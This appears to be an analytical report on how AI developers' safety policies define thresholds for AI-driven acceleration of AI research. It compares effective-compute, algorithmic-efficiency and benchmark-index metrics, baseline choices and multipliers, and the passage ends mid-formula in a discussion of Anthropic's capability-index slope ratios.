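# Choosing the progress metric and baseline period for AI research acceleration thresholds

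## What an acceleration threshold has to specify

Several developers of the most capable AI models have published safety policies listing levels of capability at which they will take stronger precautions. Most of these levels concern what one model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer instead crosses an acceleration threshold when AI progress runs a set number of times faster than it used to, in large part because of AI systems. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has set that number at two, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has set it at five.

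Acceleration thresholds are meant to address the risk of a feedback loop. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI models can do a growing share of that work. A better model speeds up the research, so its successor arrives sooner and is even better at research. If each turn of the loop shortens the next, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the danger that new capabilities and risks would emerge too quickly for the company's present oversight practices, up to the point where human control of the system is in doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the related reason that faster AI research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy, including novel weapons and sabotage by misaligned models.

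The feedback loop need not keep accelerating research, because easy ideas run out and experiments still have to wait for chips however fast a model writes the code. A modest speed-up that levels off is a much smaller problem than one that keeps compounding, and the thresholds are attempts to distinguish the two. Anthropic says its threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and concedes that this has been hard to turn into a workable test.

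Once it crosses its threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI-development activity, complete ambitious security projects, systematically assess its models' alignment, and report on all of this, subject to outside review. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals. If OpenAI crosses its own threshold, it is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its "Critical" standard, the higher of the two levels in its framework.

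Both companies pair the speed test with a test of what their models can do, and meeting either test is enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's capability test is met by a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's is met by a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one, which is fair because a faster pace becomes visible only after the faster research has produced its models.

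### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers increase it by buying more or better chips and by running them for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods took 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain level and this year's take half as many, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. That gain came from research (better model designs, training methods or data), not from hardware.

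Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If the developer in the example also doubles its training compute, to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what last year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. Effective compute has grown fourfold in a year, and this yearly growth factor is the rate of effective scaling. The amount last year's methods would have needed is always an estimate, because nobody spends the money to train the inferior version at full size.

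A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming or mathematics problems. Unlike compute, which is an input to models, benchmark scores reflect what models can do. But percentage scores are hard to use as a measure of speed because they have a ceiling. Going from 50% to 60% may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 85% to 95%, so rates of progress can't be compared until someone puts the scores on a common scale.

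A model generation is the step from one main model to its successor. OpenAI gives the example of o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Counting generations is attractive because it needs no scale, only dates and some agreement on which steps are equal in size.

### What "twice as fast" means

Performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time a developer multiplies effective compute by the same factor. Going from 1 unit to 10 improves performance about as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second step adds ten times as much effective compute. Researchers therefore usually measure progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications cover equal distances. On this scale, growth by a constant yearly factor appears as a straight line whose slope is the rate of progress.

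If effective compute starts at C and grows by a factor of g each year, after t years it is C × gᵗ, and its logarithm is log C + t × log g. Measured by that logarithm, the yearly rate of progress is log g. The acceleration multiplier, m, is the present rate divided by the baseline rate. When progress runs m times as fast, the rate becomes m × log g, or log(gᵐ), so the yearly growth factor rises from g to gᵐ.

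With a baseline of 4x a year, "twice as fast" means 16x a year, because progress at double speed fits two years at the old pace (4 × 4) into one. "Five times as fast" means 4⁵, or 1,024x a year. Anthropic defines doubling the same way, and in its illustration 9x a year becomes about 81x.

If the baseline is growth of 4x a year, someone who reads "double" as doubling that factor would look for 8x a year and call the threshold crossed too early. Growth of 8x a year is a multiplier of only log 8 / log 4, or 1.5.

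The squaring applies to quantities that grow by multiplication. Some capability scores are instead built so that equal differences in points represent roughly equal advances. On those scores, progress twice as fast means twice as many points per year.

### Five choices

An acceleration threshold has to specify what quantity counts as progress, what baseline to compare it with, how large the multiplier must be, how long the speed-up must last, and how much of it AI must have caused. If one of these is left open, whoever judges whether the threshold has been met will have to decide it, probably under some pressure and after seeing the data.

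Anthropic has had trouble specifying the quantity more than once. In March 2025 the company defined its threshold by the rate of effective scaling. In February 2026 it changed this to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. That April, Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that readers could take the new wording to mean a doubling of either progress in aggregate AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The company reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant progress. Progress and productivity differ greatly in practice because researchers are only one input to AI research. If their output doubles while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, progress will probably speed up by less than a factor of two.

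OpenAI also has a productivity threshold. Its lower level for AI self-improvement, "High", applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This tests researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective output of human researchers. A company could in principle reach this threshold in a year when progress did not speed up, for example because the easier discoveries had run out.

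The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiplier. Suppose effective compute grows 16x in a year. Against a baseline of 4x per year, the multiplier is 2, because that growth would have taken two years at the baseline rate. A baseline of 3x gives a multiplier of about 2.5, and a baseline of 6x gives about 1.5, even though current growth is the same in all three cases.

The baseline can also be a hypothetical rate, the one we would expect today if AI systems gave no significant help with AI research. Suppose progress has held steady at 4x a year but would have slowed to 2x by now without AI's help. The multiplier is 1 (no acceleration) relative to the past rate, but log 4 / log 2 = 2 relative to the hypothetical one. Since July 2026, Anthropic has required a doubling on both comparisons, so this case would not cross its threshold.

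A developer can write the multiplier as a ratio of speeds or as a fraction of the time. OpenAI uses the second form, describing a model improvement that takes one-fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024, or five times the speed. A higher multiplier is easier to distinguish from normal variation in progress, but it gives a later warning. More progress also happens while the developer confirms the speedup. Three months of confirmation would bring six months' worth of normal progress at twice the baseline speed and fifteen months' worth at five times.

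A threshold needs to specify how long a speed-up must last, because progress comes in discrete model releases. Suppose a developer normally releases an equally large improvement every six months, but one year the first arrives after three months and the second nine months later. Progress ran at double speed for the first three months but at the usual speed over the year as a whole. A threshold of double speed with no minimum duration would be met after three months and no longer met by the end of the year. OpenAI asks for a speed-up that is sustainable for several months. Anthropic specifies at least three model generations, but only for the past progress used as a baseline, not for the speed-up.

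A developer can also let a forecast replace part of the record. Anthropic's threshold applies where the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, and that wording has mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A forecast gives an earlier warning than a measured trend but is much harder for outsiders to check.

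Finally, a threshold has to specify which causes of acceleration count. Progress could double because a company tripled its spending on chips or hired many more researchers. This might be worrying for other reasons, but it would not be the feedback loop, since money and staff do not multiply themselves in the way that AI research ability might. Anthropic therefore requires that the doubling be plausibly and substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to headcount, compute or general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. "Plausibly" sets a low standard of proof, which is sensible in a safety policy because a missed crossing could do more harm than a false alarm. "Substantially" is harder to apply because the policy does not specify how much of the speed-up must come from automation. Two people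 could agree that automation accounts for a third of it and still disagree about whether the condition holds.

### The published wordings

Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on a policy page last updated on December 2. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, of April 2025. That text may change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. In *Path to Astra*, of September 1, 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework's Critical level to the cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra. The wording of Google DeepMind's comparable level, for the acceleration of machine-learning research, comes from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, of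 September 2025.

| Developer and version | Quantity counted | Baseline | Multiplier | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities, observed or expected | Both the rate expected, and the fastest extended rate observed (over at least three model generations), without significant AI contributions to AI research | 2 | Not stated | Plausibly and substantially the automation of research or engineering, with greater acceleration likely if the trend continues |
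| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Time taken by a generational model improvement, such as o1 to o3 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 | "Sustainably for several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | AI progress, metric not stated | Historical rates, period not stated | "Substantially" faster, number not stated | Not stated | Use of the model to accelerate AI development |

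## Counting effective compute and algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's first numerical acceleration threshold counted growth in effective compute, the easiest quantity to do arithmetic with. Effective compute combines the operations used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. A developer knows almost exactly how many operations a training run used, but has to estimate the efficiency gains by comparing models, and most of the disagreement is about those estimates.

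### Reading the gain from equal performance

To compare the compute that old and new methods need for equal performance, a researcher fits a line to data from existing models and uses it to estimate the missing data point.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a single capability score, C, which they fitted from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

C = k × log F + b

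where F is a model's training compute, k is how much the score gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models from one family share a recipe, so b is the same for all of them and the slope of their scores against log F gives k. With k in hand, b follows for every other model whose score and compute are known. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

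The least reliable input is k, because only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

This uncertainty matters less for a threshold on effective compute, because an analyst can be badly wrong about how fast effective compute grows and still be right about whether the rate has doubled, so long as they use one method for both periods and k has not changed. In a year when the best models gain ΔC points, the logarithm of effective compute grows by ΔC/k. Dividing the present rate by the baseline rate cancels k, so the acceleration multiplier is the ratio of the points gained. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which is growth of 16x a year if k is 0.20 and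 98x if k is 0.12. Double that rate is 1.10 points a year in both cases.

### Anthropic's 1,000x trigger

Anthropic first added an AI research threshold to its policy in version 2.0 (October 2024). Version 2.1 (March 2025) split it into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

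That acceleration counted as dramatic if Anthropic observed or projected a one-year increase in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model equal to two years of average progress from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated the average at 35x a year, so the threshold was 35², which it gave as about 1,000x. It kept this wording in version 2.2, of May 2025. A model at that level would have needed, at a minimum, security that could protect its weights from state-level attackers.

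Rounding 35² from 1,225 to 1,000 makes little difference, since a year of exactly 1,000x contains 1.94 baseline years instead of 2. The way Anthropic calculated the 35x is a bigger problem. It multiplied 4.2x a year for training compute, 2.8x for algorithmic efficiency and 3x for post-training enhancements (improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning). The 4.2x and 2.8x come from trends published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Anthropic labels the 3x an "informal estimate" and gives no source for it. Without the 3x, the baseline would be about 12x a year and the trigger about 140x.

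Over the six years of the baseline period, 3x a year compounds to 729x from post-training alone. That is not absurd, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) cites work that found post-training techniques were usually worth 5x to 30x each. But elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic counted post-training improvements in months when deciding whether a model needed fresh testing, because it had no metric for their effect. Without one, it would also have had trouble applying the 1,000x trigger.

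Anthropic gives no baseline figure in the current version, 3.4, which counts aggregate capabilities instead. Effective compute survives only in the footnote where 9x a year doubles to 81x, with the 9x made up of a 3x increase in compute and a 3x improvement in efficiency. The 9x is an illustration, not an estimate of how fast AI has progressed. A reader who took it for a revised baseline would be using a far more sensitive test than the 2025 one:

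| Growth of effective compute in one year | Years of progress at 9x a year | Years of progress at 35x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1 | 0.62 |
| 35x | 1.62 | 1 |
| 81x | 2 | 1.24 |
| 1,000x | 3.14 | 1.94 |

Each entry is the logarithm of the year's growth divided by the logarithm of the baseline growth. If a year's growth is 81x, progress is twice as fast as a baseline of 9x per year, but only 24% faster than a baseline of 35x.

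### Efficiency as a metric of its own

A threshold could exclude training compute and count only algorithmic efficiency. The argument is that AI systems that do research will improve methods long before they can build chip factories or raise money, so a feedback loop should show up in efficiency first. In principle, buying more chips would not trigger such a threshold, which is useful when budgets change as fast as they do now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists compute spending in November 2026 as growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

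The multiplier for overall progress doesn't carry over directly to efficiency, however. In Anthropic's illustration, doubling the rate of progress means raising annual growth in effective compute from 9x to 81x. If compute keeps growing 3x a year, efficiency has to grow 27x. Since 27 is 3³, that is three times efficiency's old logarithmic rate. If efficiency only doubles its logarithmic rate, to 9x a year, effective compute grows 27x and the overall multiplier is 1.5.

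More generally, let s be the share of baseline progress, measured in logarithms, that comes from efficiency. If efficiency improves e times as fast and compute grows as before, overall progress is 1 + s(e − 1) times as fast. In the illustration, s is one half. In Anthropic's 35x estimate, with post-training counted as efficiency, s is about 0.6, so efficiency would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

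A twofold threshold on efficiency would therefore give an earlier warning than one on effective compute. It would also detect a speed-up that effective compute would not show. If training compute stopped growing while efficiency growth rose from 3x to 9x a year, effective compute would still grow 9x a year. Overall progress would look normal, although the pace of research had doubled.

The drawback is that k no longer cancels. To isolate efficiency, an analyst has to subtract the capability gain that came from compute, which depends on k. Suppose the best models went from gaining 0.55 points a year to 1.10 while training compute grew 4x a year throughout. Efficiency growth would have sped up by a factor of 3.0 if k is 0.20, but by 2.4 if k is 0.12. The analyst also needs to know how much compute each model used, which developers rarely publish.

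### How fast efficiency has grown

The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study's central result is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year. Anthropic's 2.8x figure comes from the same study. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho now calls that assumption clearly false and concedes that it may have inflated the growth rate severalfold.

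Most later estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) estimates that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level falls by about 60x a year, averaged over levels with subjective weights. Ho's own best guess for Epoch AI, with post-training included, is 10x. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old and new model designs and arrived at 2.1x in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

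The last column below shows what "double speed" would mean under each estimate if training compute grows 4x a year, the average *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for the past decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure closer to 5x for the most compute-intensive models.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Effective compute growth at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
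| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | Not given | 71x |
| The 2024 study, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x | 117x |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6x | 1x to 50x | 576x |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 1,600x |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60x | Not given | 57,600x |

A fixed trigger such as 1,000x is therefore only as reliable as the baseline estimate behind it. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year, and a policy writer who started from that estimate would have set the trigger at 100x.

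There is decent evidence that algorithmic efficiency improves at least a few-fold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The available estimates don't narrow the rate much further.

The more practical danger is a change of method between the baseline and the present. If a company took the old estimate of 3x a year as its baseline and measured the present with a method that gives 10x, the multiplier for efficiency would be log 10 / log 3, or 2.1. The company would appear to have crossed a twofold threshold on efficiency even if progress had not sped up. Some of the difference may be real, since Ho thinks efficiency gains may have sped up in recent years. To separate a real speedup from the change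 of method, someone would have to apply the new method to the old period.

### Gains that depend on scale

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, which was standard in language modelling before 2017, and the Transformer, which current language models use. They compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error on text. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the Transformer at a fairly high error, and 29x as much at a lower error, which takes larger training runs to reach.

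Most other innovations they tried, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, gave small efficiency gains that did not grow with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training compute, they estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, compared with 22,000x in the 2024 study. Two changes account for 88% of the 3,360x gain on a logarithmic scale. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7x.

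If this is right, some of the apparently steady progress in research comes from applying growing budgets to one or two old ideas. A developer that discovers nothing new but trains a Transformer with ten times the compute will measure a larger efficiency gain over the LSTM than before. More chips then raise both factors in effective compute, physical compute and measured efficiency, so counting efficiency alone no longer removes the effect of spending.

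The choice of reference method also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against Transformers that lack one recent refinement. With those Transformers as the reference, the baseline growth rate would be zero, so a threshold could not usefully be set at twice that rate. An efficiency threshold therefore has to be defined by its reference method as well as its baseline period.

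*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. With compute fixed at T, capabilities stop rising at T², however good the algorithms become. In this model, automated researchers could not produce a sustained acceleration without more chips. They might make many discoveries that had no effect on effective compute until the chips arrived.

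How far the finding extends to current models is uncertain. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models, and the results at 2023 compute levels extrapolate the fitted lines across several orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for scale-dependence among larger models and assumed there was none. Epoch AI's Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale. He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

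### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids several of these problems because it is small and completely public. Contestants use eight standard chips to train a model to a fixed prediction error on a fixed dataset as fast as possible. The starting point was the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Every record comes with its code, so nobody has to guess how much compute a contestant used or whether two models perform equally well.

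METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records that 36 contributors set on the main track between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over those 22 months, a 31x speed-up, or about 6.5x a year.

METR also sorted the records by the origin of the idea. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7x speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6x, which multiply to roughly the total. The first 20 records came mostly from catching up with published research. In one of them, a 30% gain came from adopting a newly released library. Anyone using May 2024 to January 2025 as a baseline for research progress would be counting the adoption of work done years earlier.

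The speedrun also measures time rather than operations. Some of the improvements let the chips do the same arithmetic faster, which saves time but leaves training compute unchanged. METR cites two analyses that count operations and go back to the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, one by Parker Whitfill and the other in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Both put the gain at only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. This is lower than any estimate in the table above, as one would expect if the largest gains appear only at scale and if better data, which the speedrun rules out, accounts for much of the gain elsewhere.

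As of April 2026, four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements, though not clearly different from recent human ones. The records include only successful attempts, and nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used. In July, METR (2026) still warned that such contributions are hard to measure against human effort.

Agents have since achieved more in a related contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May in which two agents made about 10,000 runs and improved on the best human result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 14,000 chip-hours. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Anthropic's Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps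 to 2,726, against a human record of 2,600. These results show that agents can find efficiency gains on their own. They are weak evidence of the pace of progress at the frontier, because training a tiny model is one small part of AI research and tricks that work at 124 million parameters may not work at a thousand times that size.

### Reinforcement learning, thinking time, data and secrecy

The standard estimates suit models whose training compute went almost entirely into pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Two models with the same total compute can perform quite differently depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the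 best share for reinforcement learning rises with model size even among small models, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. So k can be read from a single line of performance against compute only if one assumes that each developer divided its compute well.

Reinforcement learning at scale also shows how one discovery can look like an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists work from August 2025 which found that reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, were as large an algorithmic improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency. If a gain like that arrived within a single year, on top of ordinary growth of 9x, effective compute would grow 90x, which would meet a twofold threshold. On top of ordinary growth of 35x, the same gain would give a multiplier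 of 1.65. Either result could occur without any contribution from AI systems.

Reasoning models get part of their advantage from inference-time compute, the compute used to answer. Effective compute leaves this out. If a developer lets the same model think ten times longer and its scores rise, an analyst who looks only at scores and training compute will record a gain in efficiency. Holding thinking time constant would prevent this error, but the measurement would then miss improvements in how well models use extra time.

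Another approach is to track the price of achieving a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) does this for open models and finds an efficiency gain of around 3x a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the figure varies strongly with the score chosen. Because the figure reflects the cost of running models, not training them, it could supplement a training measure but not replace one.

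Better data counts as an efficiency gain even when a company has simply bought it, so a jump in data spending would look like faster research. Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the measured efficiency gains and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it.

Training on other models' outputs also distorts estimates of algorithmic efficiency. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of about thirtyfold if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their sample for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled.

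All of these measurements are harder because leading developers rarely disclose training compute. Public estimates therefore rest on a handful of models, and small samples can give absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, according to outside estimates. Extrapolating that one-month fivefold gain to a full year gives an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

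A developer knows its own compute figures, but these may not be enough to judge whether it has reached its own threshold. Anthropic's 2025 trigger concerned the world's most capable model, whoever had made it. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its capability index. To apply the 2025 wording that month using that ranking, Anthropic would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had used.

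### The 2025 forecasting pilot

The most careful published definition of an acceleration in effective compute comes from a survey reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025). METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting, how likely a threefold acceleration was. They defined this as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At Anthropic's 35x a year, that would require growth of 35³, or about 43,000x, in each of the two years.

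METR defined the scale-up between two models as the extra compute a team would have needed to reach the later model's performance using algorithms from the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Without those three months, the old methods would fail for trivial reasons and the gain would look too large. To compare performance, METR imagined a panel of experts, rather than a benchmark, who would investigate both models and judge their relative economic value. This comparison covers reasoning models and other post-training gains, which measures based on text prediction miss, but no one can calculate the result.

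The median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Despite the careful definition, METR saw signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, while the superforecasters were split on this. The definition doesn't mention general intelligence and only requires a rate to triple, which can happen from any starting level.

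METR's summary may have confused readers because it describes the event as the past three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. That implies a baseline of roughly 2022 to 2025, whereas the formal question used 2018 to 2024. The two are equivalent only if progress was equally fast in both periods.

The probabilities are weak evidence because they come from 18 participants, who disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The answers about the components are more useful for designing a threshold. Both groups thought a significant acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and expected post-training to be the most likely component to speed up. But Anthropic had only an informal estimate for post-training, and in 2026 Epoch AI still found too little public data to work out a trend for it.

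## Counting benchmark gains with a capability index

Benchmark scores are easier to obtain than effective compute, because a developer can test a rival's model without knowing how much compute went into it. Anthropic's current threshold is based on progress in aggregate AI capabilities, which the company has tracked since April 2026 with an index built from benchmark scores.

### Why single benchmarks run out

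Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. When a benchmark is new, most models score close to zero, and a few years later the best ones score close to 100%. At either end, a much better model scores only slightly higher.

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a range. A thousand questions of equal difficulty would distinguish similar models very precisely, but only if the models were near that level. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the measurement gets noisier.

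Calculating an acceleration multiplier requires comparable measurements from both the baseline period and the present, but few benchmarks remain useful that long. A capability index links older benchmarks to their harder successors, using the scores of models tested on both to estimate how much harder each successor is.

### From scores to a common scale

The method comes from the design of exams and psychological tests. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of models that link a trait nobody can observe directly to the answers people give. For AI models the trait is general capability. Ho and colleagues, who built the score C used above to estimate algorithmic efficiency, predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

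score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark with a large α has a steep curve, so scores rise from low to high over a small range of capability and the benchmark saturates quickly.

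Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and that model P scores 73% on it and model Q 88%. The inverse of the logistic function turns a score p into log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. P therefore has a capability of about 1 and Q about 2.

Both models also take a hard benchmark, where P scores 12% and Q scores 50%. Q's score puts the benchmark's difficulty at 2. P's capability is one unit below that, and a score of 12% corresponds to −2, so the slope is 2. A newer model, R, takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88%, which corresponds to 2. Solving 2 = 2 × (C − 2) gives R a capability of 3.

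R would probably have scored about 95% on the easy benchmark. Each model is one unit above the previous one on the index, but the gains on that benchmark would be 15 and then 7 percentage points, so someone who looked only at it would conclude that progress was slowing. If the three models came out a year apart, progress was steady at one unit a year. If R instead came out six months after Q, the rate doubled to two units a year.

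The example also shows why saturated benchmarks give poor estimates. An error of two percentage points on the easy benchmark shifts the estimated capability by 0.08 units for a model scoring 50%, but by about 0.44 for one scoring 95%. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates the same effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. On the scale of Epoch AI's public index, a score of 50% would put a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% would put it at 176 ± 4.

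Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so an analyst estimates them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer. The data determine only relative positions, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues therefore set one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. The choice of units doesn't affect an acceleration multiplier, because the units cancel.

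The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method, on a different scale, to a growing dataset that now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, has an ECI of about 142 and scored 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath. Separate indices cover mathematics and software engineering. The software engineering index is closer to the work that a feedback loop in AI research would depend on, though it leaves out most of what makes a good researcher.

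### Testing for a bend in the trend

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a trend line with one bend to the frontier models, which are those that beat every earlier model when they came out. The slope ratio is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. This ratio is an acceleration multiplier whose baseline is the period before the bend.

They tried this on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

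However, when the simulated data contained no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the trend really doubled in one period in ten and the test caught every doubling, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On data from real models, it reported a near-doubling of the trend in 2024, before anyone attributed much progress to automated AI researchers.

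### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview jump

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected cybersecurity partners, was the first to include a slope ratio. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to make its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI).

The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared with scores on Epoch AI's index. Not every model is tested on every benchmark, and models with fewer results get wider error bars.

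Anthropic uses only its own models for the trend. It takes each model at its best setting and drops any that did not advance the company's frontier. This leaves only eight points up to Claude Opus 4.6, the frontier model before Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that the old trend was steady enough that a real departure would still stand out.

Ho and colleagues estimated the breakpoint from the fit, whereas Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three preceding models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The same data therefore show either slightly less than a doubling or far more than one, depending on the breakpoint, and the threshold does not determine which breakpoint to use.

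Much of this range comes from how long the later segment is. Anthropic subsequently placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old line rising 13.6 points a year. If the later segment lasts T years, the frontier gains 13.6T points from the old trend and 5.8 from the jump, which makes the ratio roughly

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

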